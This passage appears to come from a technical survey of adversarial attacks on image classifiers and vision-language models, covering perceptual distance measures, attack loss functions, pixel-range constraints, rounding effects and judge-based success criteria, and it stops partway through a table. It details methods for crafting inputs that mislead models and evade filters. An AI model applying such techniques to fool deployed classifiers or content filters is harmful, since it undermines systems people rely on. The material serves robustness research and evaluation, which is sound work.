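Sharif and colleagues used SSIM to prepare the photographs for their ℓ2 study. They started from an image at distance 6 with either high or low SSIM, then took gradient steps towards a wrong answer, rescaling the perturbation to a length of 6 each time. People labelled 89% of the high-SSIM images correctly but only 57% of the low-SSIM ones, so SSIM reflected differences in recognisability that the ℓ2 length did not.

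SSIM fails as a general definition of likeness, though. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original portrait with uniform noise added. By the standard Sharif and colleagues apply to norms, a high SSIM is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

### Colour difference

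CIEDE2000 is an international standard formula for how different two colours look. It describes each colour by its lightness L, chroma C (roughly, its vividness) and hue H, and combines the differences:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

The weights S and R depend on the colours, and researchers fitted them to large studies of human judgements. (The full formula has three more constants, which are usually 1.) Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual reading of the result:

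| ΔE | Visibility |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Imperceptible |
| 1 to 2 | Perceptible on close examination |
| 2 to 10 | Perceptible at a glance |
| Above 10 | Different colours |

Zhao and colleagues measure the colour difference across a whole image by computing ΔE at every pixel and taking the ℓ2 norm of the results. Their first attack, PerC-C&W, replaces the ℓ2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with this measure, so it minimises colour difference plus c times a misclassification loss. It has to search for a suitable c for each image.

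Their second attack, PerC-AL, avoids that search by alternating between two kinds of step. While the classifier is right, the attack steps in the direction that makes the target class more likely. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack steps in the direction that reduces the colour difference. After each step, it clips the pixel values to the valid range and rounds them to whole numbers. The image crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, and the attack returns the misclassified version with the smallest colour difference.

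Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, using Inception v3 as the classifier. With a chosen target class and the largest number of steps tried, all the attacks in the next table succeeded on every image. The last column shows a typical colour difference per pixel, calculated by dividing the total colour difference by 299, the square root of the number of pixels.

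| Attack | Distance minimised | Mean ℓ2 | Mean largest change, in levels | Total colour difference | Typical ΔE per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.4 | 0.38 |
| DDN, a fast ℓ2 attack | ℓ2 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.7 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | CIEDE2000 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.8 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | CIEDE2000 | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.1 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL halved DDN's colour difference, but its perturbation was 38% larger in ℓ2 and its peak was more than twice as high. All four typical colour differences are well below 1, the threshold of visibility, so few people may be able to see the improvement when perturbations only just cross the decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues also say that the benefit may be slight when perturbations are small.

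A perceptual distance should matter more when the attacker wants the model to be confident in its mistake. When attacks had to push another class's logit 40 above the correct one, the typical ΔE was 0.39 for PerC-AL, 0.80 for DDN and 1.93 for an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. At such high confidence levels, PerC-AL's images also survived JPEG compression better than DDN's.

The colour attacks work best in smooth, strongly coloured regions and poorly in smooth, dull ones. Zhao and colleagues tried a variant that gives each pixel's colour difference a smaller weight where the surrounding 3 × 3 squares vary a lot, which moves the changes into textured areas. They judged visibility by the formula and example images, and did not test it with viewers. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) presents a method that needs less computation. It builds the perturbation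 directly in CIELAB, a colour space in which the ordinary ℓ2 distance between two pixels approximates the perceived difference.

### Distances between network features

SSIM and CIEDE2000 rest on formulas that people designed. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, instead compares how an image-recognition network responds to two images. It passes both through the network and records the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of channel activations to length 1. It then divides each layer's values by the square root of the layer's width times its height, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

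d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version also weights the channels to fit human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) leaves out these weights and mostly uses AlexNet as the network.

DISTS, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020, also compares network features, but through SSIM-like formulas. For each channel, it compares the two images' average activations, which mainly reflect texture, and measures the correlation between their activation maps, which reflects structure. The distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of these similarities. Because averages ignore position, two patches of grass with different blades can have a small DISTS distance. Shirian and colleagues found lower LPIPS and DISTS values for some of their capped ℓ1 perturbations on ImageNet, though these values are computed from the images rather than reported by viewers.

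Laidlaw and colleagues built two fixed-budget attacks around LPIPS. The stronger, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack or LPA, maximises

−m(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

Here m is the margin and ε is the LPIPS budget. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows in proportion to any excess. The weight λ multiplies the distance term, whereas c multiplies the misclassification loss. The attack makes five runs, starting with λ = 0.01 and multiplying λ by ten whenever a run ends outside the budget. Before each step, it measures how quickly LPIPS grows in the chosen direction and sets the step length accordingly. If the final image is outside the budget, the attack moves it back inside.

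The other attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), looks for the step that lowers the margin most for a given change in LPIPS. Under ℓ2 this step follows the gradient, but under LPIPS it depends on how every feature responds to every pixel value. Computing it exactly would require inverting a very large matrix, so PPGD approximates it with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method.

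### How visible the attacks are

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a study on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second, and said whether the images were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the images were identical, participants still answered "different" 4.1% of the time. Each cell below gives a budget and the share of "different" answers at that budget.

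| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| ℓ2 | 2.4: 8% | 4.7: 12% | 9.4: 51% |
| PPGD | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
| LPA | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

These figures support the usual ImageNet budgets. People rarely noticed a change of 4/255 in ℓ∞ at a one-second glance, and the standard ℓ2 budget of 3 lies between two sizes that they noticed in 8% and 12% of pairs. Doubling the ℓ∞ budget to 8/255 made the change much easier to see. The study does not establish how visible a change of 8/255 is on CIFAR-10, whose images are far smaller.

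Across the attacks and budgets, the average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. LPIPS predicted visibility better than ℓ2 even when the network was untrained. However, the correlation is between averages for groups of images, so it does not show that LPIPS ranks individual images correctly.

LPIPS also covers several kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on LPIPS-limited adversarial examples, then attacked it with five other methods, including small spatial distortions and recolouring. The classifier withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for a model trained against ℓ2 changes and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ∞ changes.

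### Attacking the measuring instrument

An attack that optimises against LPIPS can look for images that are close by that measure but look different to people. The table above may show this effect. At the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, people noticed 27% of LPA's changes but only 9% of PPGD's, though part of the gap may be because some PPGD images used less of the budget. Either way, Laidlaw and colleagues' description of LPA's images as imperceptible is too generous at this setting.

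*R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version of LPIPS trained to resist such manipulation. When this version replaced LPIPS as the limit on the LPA and PPGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the classifier trained against LPIPS changes was highly vulnerable, although it had held up relatively well against the original attacks. The two distances need not share a scale, so the same numerical budget may permit more visible changes under one than the other. Still, the result shows that robustness measured with one learned distance may not carry over to another.

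Results also depend on the network that computes the distance and on how the attack returns an image to the budget. Under ℓ2, an attack can do this by shortening the perturbation. No such formula gives the nearest image within an LPIPS budget, because the permitted region is not convex. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations: a bisection search along the straight line back to the original, and Newton's method, which repeatedly steps in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. They applied both to the same LPIPS-trained ImageNet-100 classifier, with these accuracies:

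| Attack | Network that computes LPIPS | Accuracy with bisection | Accuracy with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |

The budget was 0.5 with AlexNet and 0.25 with the classifier, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. Even after this adjustment, the accuracy of a single model ranges from 2.4% to 53.8%. LPIPS results are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with its network, layers, weights and projection method. Comparison is even harder when the attacked classifier is also used to compute the distance, because each model is then measured with a different distance function.

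The attacks also require much more computation than an ordinary gradient attack. LPA runs 40 steps for each of its five values of λ, which takes about 600 forward and 400 backward passes through the classifier and AlexNet together. An ordinary 40-step gradient attack takes 40 of each.

### The cost of moving brightness

Wasserstein distance treats an image as piles of brightness and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into another. Scale both images so that their values add up to 1. Let T_ij be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and let D_ij be the distance between those pixels. Then:

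W(x, x′) = the minimum of Σ T_ij D_ij, where T_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j T_ij = x_i and Σ_i T_ij = x′_j

Moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. If a single white dot on a black background moves k pixels, the Wasserstein distance is k, whereas the ℓ2 distance is √2 however far the dot moves. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that Wasserstein distance also grows roughly in line with the strength of common real-world changes to images, while ℓ2 distance does not. However, both images must have the same total brightness, so an attack under this measure cannot simply make a picture lighter or darker.

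Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, turned the distance into an attack. It takes a gradient step towards misclassification and then projects the image back to within a Wasserstein radius ε. An exact projection has one unknown for every pair of pixels, or more than a million for one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image. Wong and colleagues therefore add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread brightness over many routes and makes the problem much easier to solve. Their method repeats three updates:

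1. Rescale the rows of T to match the original image.
2. Rescale the columns to match the projected image.
3. Adjust a price on transport to bring the total cost towards ε.

They also let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, which leaves at most 25 unknowns per pixel.

The attack begins with a small radius and enlarges it every few steps until the classifier makes a mistake, which gives an approximate minimum distance for each image. On CIFAR-10, attacks with a radius of 0.1 reduced a standard network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network with proven robustness to small ℓ∞ changes fell only from 66% to 61%, and a network trained against Wasserstein attacks kept 76% accuracy.

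These robust accuracies may be too high, because the projection was inexact. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested it on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one to within 0.5 of the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but projected Sinkhorn left them between 0.267 and 0.437 apart, depending on the strength of the entropy term. It therefore left part of the allowed perturbation unused, as did the ℓ1 attacks that clipped after projecting. Wu and colleagues replaced it with an exact projection, which uses bisection to find the Lagrange multiplier for the transport constraint. At a radius of 0.005, their attacks cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% for the earlier attack.

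Robustness is also harder to prove under the Wasserstein distance. Many proof methods begin with the range of values that each pixel can take. Even a small Wasserstein budget can allow any one pixel to lose all its intensity to its neighbours or be filled from them. As Wong and colleagues explain, each pixel's range then runs from its minimum to its maximum, and the resulting guarantee is worthless.

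### Whether the change needs to be invisible

All these distances are based on the assumption that a good attack is hard to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that real attackers seldom face this restriction. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to get through. They will put up with cropping, a thick border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight.

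Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom, from most to least restricted:

- The attacker must make a change to a given input that nobody can detect.
- The attacker may change a given input visibly but must preserve its content.
- The attacker may supply any input that looks genuine.
- The attacker may supply any input with a required kind of content, such as a picture of some cat.
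- The attacker may supply anything at all.

Only the first requires an invisible change. They ask researchers who adopt a set of rules for security reasons to describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules would apply. By that test, a better model of human vision makes an attack more realistic only if somebody can compare the altered image with the original.

The objection is strong against claims about security, but Gilmer and colleagues accept other reasons to study small perturbations. One is to learn how sensitive a model is. Zhao, Liu and Larson, who recolour photographs with a filter in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, note that small, imperceptible changes were originally meant only as an abstraction. When small changes are used this way, it matters more that the distance is easy to compute and reproduce than that it matches human vision. An ℓp norm requires no network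 or human data, and anyone with the two images gets the same number. Goodfellow's lecture defends norms as convenient to implement and study mathematically, but also shows that ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 can all place a digit closer to one of another class than to a noisy copy of itself.

Norms also provide a minimum test of robustness. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people answered "different" for 7% of pairs with an ℓ∞ change of 2/255, against 4.1% for identical pairs. If such a change misleads a model, the model has failed on an image that almost everyone sees as the same, whatever distance an evaluator prefers. Passing the test shows much less, since the study's ImageNet-100 model trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 55.7% accuracy at 4/255 but only 4.6% against small spatial distortions that people noticed in 17% of pairs.

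An evaluator can use an ℓp norm for the main measurement and add a perceptual distance where visibility matters. Some solvers make this fairly easy. For example, Rony and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian attack works with ℓ1, ℓ2, SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS. Sharif and colleagues recommend also testing with people if an evaluator claims that people cannot see a change.

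## Writing misclassification as a loss that can be minimised

With any choice of distance, the attack also needs a measure of how close the classifier is to a mistake, because the predicted label alone has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Suppose the two highest logits for a handwritten digit are 9.0 for "3" and 7.0 for "8". A small change to one pixel moves them to 8.9 and 7.1. The predicted label is still "3", but the gap between the logits has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.8.

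Attacks therefore replace the condition that the classifier must err with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. For an untargeted attack, the margin will do. For a targeted attack on class t, the equivalent is the highest other logit minus the target's logit. The attack then minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

subject to the box constraint. The penalty weight c sets how much misclassification counts against size, and attacks usually have to search for it, as the next section explains. Many different functions meet the condition on f. They agree about which images count as successes, but their slopes elsewhere differ, and the slopes are what guide the search.

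### Seven losses on the same task

Carlini and Wagner compared seven such functions on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they tried 20 values of c in a binary search and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size for each variable, at each value. They tested each loss with three ways of keeping pixel values in range. The losses ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they published only the MNIST figures.

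In the table, F_t is the softmax probability of the target class, Z_t is the target's logit, and (a)⁺ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) is a smooth version of (a)⁺. The table describes f₁ and f₅ in words because their printed formulas do not meet the paper's own condition. Each result is the mean ℓ2 distance, with the success rate in brackets, when a tanh formula kept the pixels in range.

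| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target class, with a constant added | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂: (highest other probability − F_t)⁺ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃: softplus(highest other probability − F_t) − log 2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄: (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
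| f₅: a different logarithmic function of F_t | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f₆: (highest other logit − Z_t)⁺ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇: softplus(highest other logit − Z_t) − log 2 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The two logit losses, f₆ and f₇, always succeeded and gave small distances, and f₅ came close to them. The losses that use probabilities without a logarithm, f₂ to f₄, often failed. Cross-entropy never failed, but its mean distances were 25% to 29% higher than those of f₆. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, which earlier work had favoured, the worst performer of the seven, but on these figures that is true only among the losses that always succeeded.

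The table's ranking of the losses is more reliable than its absolute numbers. When Carlini and Wagner later compare their finished ℓ2 attack with older ones on MNIST, its mean distances are 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the easiest, random and hardest targets, well below those for f₆ in the table. Squaring these means gives 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76, which are fairly close to the f₆ figures. The table may therefore show squared distances, which the attack minimises. The smaller figures are better reference distances for this attack.

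### Averages that leave out the failures

For the hardest target, the mean perturbation size is 2.93 for f₂ and 6.03 for f₆, but these means are not directly comparable because they cover different instances. The mean for f₂ covers only the 18% of instances on which it succeeded, which are presumably the easy ones, while the mean for f₆ covers every instance.

In the f₂ row, the mean falls from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93 as the target gets harder. For any single image, the hardest target cannot need a smaller change than the easiest one, so the mean can only fall because difficult images drop out of it.

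An attack can have a lower mean distance than another while doing worse on every image. Suppose ten images have smallest misleading distances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. An attack that finds all of them exactly has a mean of 5.5. A second attack succeeds only on the two easiest images and overshoots by 20%, giving distances of 1.2 and 2.4, so its mean over its successes is 1.8.

An evaluator can avoid this by comparing two attacks only on images where both succeed, or by giving each failure an infinite distance and reporting the median. Under the second rule, the median for f₂ on the hardest target is infinite because f₂ failed on more than half of the instances. The robustness–perturbation curve treats failures the same way, since an image on which the attack never succeeds counts as correctly classified at every budget.

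A success rate is also misleading without a distance. When Carlini and Wagner clipped pixel values after each step instead of using tanh, f₃'s success rate on the hardest target rose from 17% to 59%, but its mean distance rose from 3.09 to 24.01. With the same clipping, f₆ succeeded every time with a mean distance of 5.89.

### Why logits guide the search better

Carlini and Wagner drew a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along each line, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns a steady rise in a logit into an S-shaped rise in probability, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary.

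For two classes, the table below shows how much each loss changes when the gap between the correct and target logits shrinks by one unit, at different distances from the boundary.

| Gap still to close | Logit difference | Target's probability | Cross-entropy for the correct class | Cross-entropy for the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
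| 5 | 1 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A small step of length s adds s to the size of the perturbation and takes c × slope × s off the penalty, so it lowers their sum only if c is greater than 1/slope. For a probability-based loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs a c of about a million to start moving, which matches the average c of 10⁶ for f₄. Near the boundary, the same c makes the penalty about 500,000 times as strong as the size term. The search then moves in the direction where the loss falls fastest, and the length of the perturbation has almost no effect on its path. The slope of a logit difference hardly changes during the search, so one value of c can suit all of it.

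Carlini and Wagner apply this explanation to both cross-entropy (f₁) and f₄, but it fits f₄ better. The last column shows that cross-entropy for the target class is steepest far from the boundary, at least in exact arithmetic. That would explain why f₁ never failed, but not why its perturbations were larger.

Because computers round numbers, very large logits can erase the gradient of any loss that passes through the softmax. This rounding protected networks trained with defensive distillation. During training, the method divides the logits by a constant, typically 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large. It does not divide them at test time. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean sum of the absolute logits was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The distilled network's probabilities for the wrong classes were so small that 32-bit arithmetic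 rounded them, and the gradients, to zero. The older attack of Szegedy and colleagues stalled on such networks with cross-entropy but worked with a logit loss. Dividing the logits by 100 again would also have restored its gradients. That division did not help the fast gradient sign method, however, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

The code that Carlini (2016) released for the attacks therefore requires a model's output before the softmax. Passing it probabilities by mistake would turn f₆ into f₂.

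### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its predicted classes, but it makes the logit difference and its gradient 1,000 times as large. The logit difference therefore still depends on the arbitrary scale of the logits, and extreme scaling could in principle hide its gradients as well.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how much the scale of the logits can affect attacks that use cross-entropy. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that returns the image to the permitted region after every step. With the model's own logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by factors of up to 1,000 did not change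 the classifier's decisions, but the attack then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

Their remedy is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. With the sign that Rony and colleagues use, which suits minimisation, it is

DLR⁺(x) = m(x) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 8, 5 and 1, the margin is 2 and the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 gives 2,000/5,000, which is still 0.4, and adding a constant to every logit cancels out. The ratio is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the image, and it never exceeds 1. It also favours images whose two highest logits are close together and well above the third, which steers the search towards a change of answer.

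The targeted version replaces the margin with Z_y − Z_t, and Z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Without the second replacement, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the ratio would stay at 1 and its gradient would be zero. The untargeted ratio needs at least three classes and the targeted one at least four.

Croce and Hein tested the losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. With their version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the logit difference and 48.53% under DLR. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so most of the gain comes from dropping cross-entropy. DLR's advantage over the logit difference is mainly that it is more consistent, since on individual models the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more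 than 5% better. For models trained against ℓ2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

### Keeping pixel values in range

Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing the box constraint.

Clipping after each step sets a pixel value of 1.03 back to 1. This is simple, but solvers such as Adam carry over information from earlier steps, and clipping changes the image without updating that information.

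Clipping inside the objective lets the solver's variable go out of range and clips only the copy that enters the classifier. If the variable reaches 1.3, the classifier receives 1, and a slight change to the variable does not alter that input. The slope is therefore zero, so it does not direct the solver to a lower value even when one would be better.

The tanh method changes the variable. The solver adjusts an unrestricted number wᵢ for each pixel value, and the altered image is

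xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result always lies between 0 and 1. These are the mean distances for the logit loss f₆, which succeeded on every instance with all three methods:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
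| tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective was clearly the worst. Clipping after each step and the tanh substitution were almost equal, with clipping slightly better for the random and hardest targets. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless built their ℓ2 attack on tanh, which lets any standard solver run without modification. The drawback is that a pixel value v responds less to changes in w as it nears black or white. Its rate of change is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.02 for a value of 0.01 and zero for pure black or white. A pure black pixel would also need an infinite w, which the attack avoids by multiplying the tanh term by slightly more than ½. Rony and colleagues went back to clipping after each step.

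The same device can also limit the size of the change. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) set each change to ε · tanh of a free variable, so no value can move by more than ε.

### Rounding to 256 levels

Saving the altered image to a standard file rounds each value to the nearest of 256 levels, so a change of less than half a level to an original pixel disappears.

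How much this matters depends on the size of the image. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, with a random target, needed mean distances of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of values in the image gives typical changes of about 16, 1.5 and 0.47 levels. The typical change on ImageNet is therefore below the half-level threshold.

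Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to weaken their examples only slightly. Where it did undo an attack, they repaired the image with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time by whole levels, and this search never failed. They counted successes only after rounding. Other researchers have often skipped this step. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published attack and verification tools with their default settings and checked the results again after conversion to whole levels. Fourteen of the tools lost successes. These are some of the results:

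| Attack | Test images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' penalty attack | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| Iterated fast gradient sign method | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign method | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |

Rounding to whole pixel levels most affects the attacks that look for the smallest change, as clipping to a cap did, because they stop just past the boundary. The iterated sign method loses nothing because it moves in whole levels. The single-step version used ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, and changing it to 76/255 removed even its small loss. The 10% for Carlini and Wagner's attack is hard to reconcile with their own account unless the run omitted the greedy repair, which seems likely.

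Bu and colleagues also warn about the final bisection step in some attack libraries, which moves the altered image back towards the original until it only just misleads the model. This step brings back fractional pixel values even when the attack itself used whole levels.

Images whose pixels take only whole levels are a subset of all images with values from 0 to 1, so the smallest misleading change among them is at least as large as the smallest in the full set. Both distances are valid, but the continuous one describes the network and the rounded one describes a system that accepts image files. A report should state which distance it gives, and measure that distance and the attack's success on the same version of the image.

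### When the model answers in text

All of these losses assume a fixed list of classes with one correct answer. An image-captioning model has no such list, so an evaluator must first decide what counts as a wrong answer. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that treating every caption as a class would create more classes than there are training images and count two phrasings of the same description as different answers.

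Chen and colleagues kept the logit loss and applied it to image captions word by word. At each position, the loss is the highest other word's logit minus the target word's, and the attack minimises the sum over the caption. With randomly chosen target captions, it succeeded 95.8% of the time. A looser version requires only certain keywords, and for each keyword uses the position where its logit is closest to being the highest. This loss can be low even when a keyword is missing from the caption. If "dog" and "cat" are the two leading candidates for the second word, both have a low loss, but only one can appear there. The attack therefore includes a rule that stops a keyword from using a position where another keyword already has the highest logit.

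A low loss still does not guarantee success in newer models, so an attack can be confirmed only by checking the generated text. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes attacks on 200 photographs that aimed to make a model answer "A coconut." The first stage of the attack, which works on the image encoder alone, reached its low-loss threshold on 47 of them. On 9 of those 47, the target word never appeared when the model wrote its caption freely.

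Some tasks still allow a precise condition. For object detection, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts a targeted attack as successful when the overlap score between the model's box and the attacker's chosen box is above 0.5. For short answers, *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) defines a loss on the first generated token (a word or part of a word). Minimising this loss lowers the probability of a set of correct variants, such as "yes" and "Yeah". It also raises the probability of chosen wrong answers, because no set can include every correct phrasing.

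To compare the meanings of free-form descriptions, researchers now often use a second language model as a judge. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses separate instructions for deciding whether two texts are close in meaning and whether they differ. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similarity score from 0 to 1, where 0.3 to 0.5 means a shared theme but different descriptions. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) uses much the same instructions on one-sentence descriptions of the attacked image and the target image. Under these instructions, the judge should overlook fine details and give a high score even if one text contains extra information, so a description that mentions both the original object and the target can pass.

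Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a judge to rebuild the missing classes. They aim to prove robustness by adding random noise to an image many times and taking the most common answer. The judge groups each new answer with earlier ones that have the same meaning, or starts a new group if there are none. They also allow for the judge's mistakes. With two groups and an error rate e that is the same in both directions, a counted share of q corresponds to a true share of (q − e)/(1 − 2e). A count of 90% with 5% errors gives a true share of 94.4%, because symmetrical errors pull a large majority towards one half. If e is unknown but below one half, a majority count is still a safe lower estimate of the true share. This reasoning would fail if the judge erred mostly in one direction.

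The choice of condition can change the measured robustness severalfold. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs to make a model identify a different object, then asked the model separate questions about each altered image. Under their strict criterion, the model must answer that the target is the main object, that the target is present and that the original object is absent. The table compares this criterion with one that requires only the second answer, for 469 pairs of images.

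| ℓ∞ budget | Model confirms the target | Model meets the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The budget that misleads the model on half of the pairs lies between 2/255 and 4/255 by the first criterion, and between 4/255 and 8/255 by the second. Zhang and colleagues tested the images at whole levels, so rounding does not inflate these rates. But they used a single language model to judge all the answers and did not check its judgments against human ones.

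## Setting the weight between small size and success

Before an attack can minimise the combined objective, it needs a value for the penalty weight c:

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

If c is too small, the total is lowest when the image is left almost unaltered, despite the penalty, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the size of the change has little effect on the total.

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack, put the weight on the size of the change instead of the loss, minimising c · ‖δ‖ + loss. They describe a line search for "the minimum c>0" at which the attack succeeds. Taken literally, this searches the wrong end of the range, because as c approaches zero, size stops mattering, so the attack succeeds more easily but makes a larger change. The largest c that still succeeds gives the smallest change. Dividing their objective by c gives ‖δ‖ + (1/c) · loss, so a weight of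 10 on size is equivalent to a weight of 0.1 on the loss. When the weight is on the loss, the smallest successful weight gives the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by describing the older method as a search for whichever c gives the closest adversarial example.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose an attack can change a single pixel value, by δ, and the margin is 1 − 5δ. Counting a point on the decision boundary as a changed answer, the smallest misleading change is 0.2. Take the squared size, and a hinge loss, which stays at zero once the classifier is wrong:

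δ² + c · max(0, 1 − 5δ)

When δ is below 0.2, the slope of this objective is 2δ − 5c, which is zero at δ = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at δ = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and fails. With c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary at 0.2. For any larger c, the objective falls until δ = 0.2 and rises after that, so the minimum stays at exactly 0.2, even when c is 100.

The hinge can be replaced with the softplus, log(1 + exp(1 − 5δ)), which for two classes is the cross-entropy of the wrong class. This loss keeps falling as δ grows, even after the classifier errs. With c = 1, the minimum is therefore at about δ = 0.485, more than twice the necessary change of 0.2. Only c = 0.16 puts the minimum at 0.2.

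If the hinge is combined with |δ| instead of its square, the objective has a constant slope of 1 − 5c before the boundary. The best δ is therefore 0 when c is below 0.2 and jumps to 0.2 when c is above 0.2. When c is exactly 0.2, every δ from 0 to 0.2 is equally good.

| c | Squared size, hinge | Squared size, softplus | Plain size, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1 (fails) | 0.066 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
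| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.120 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
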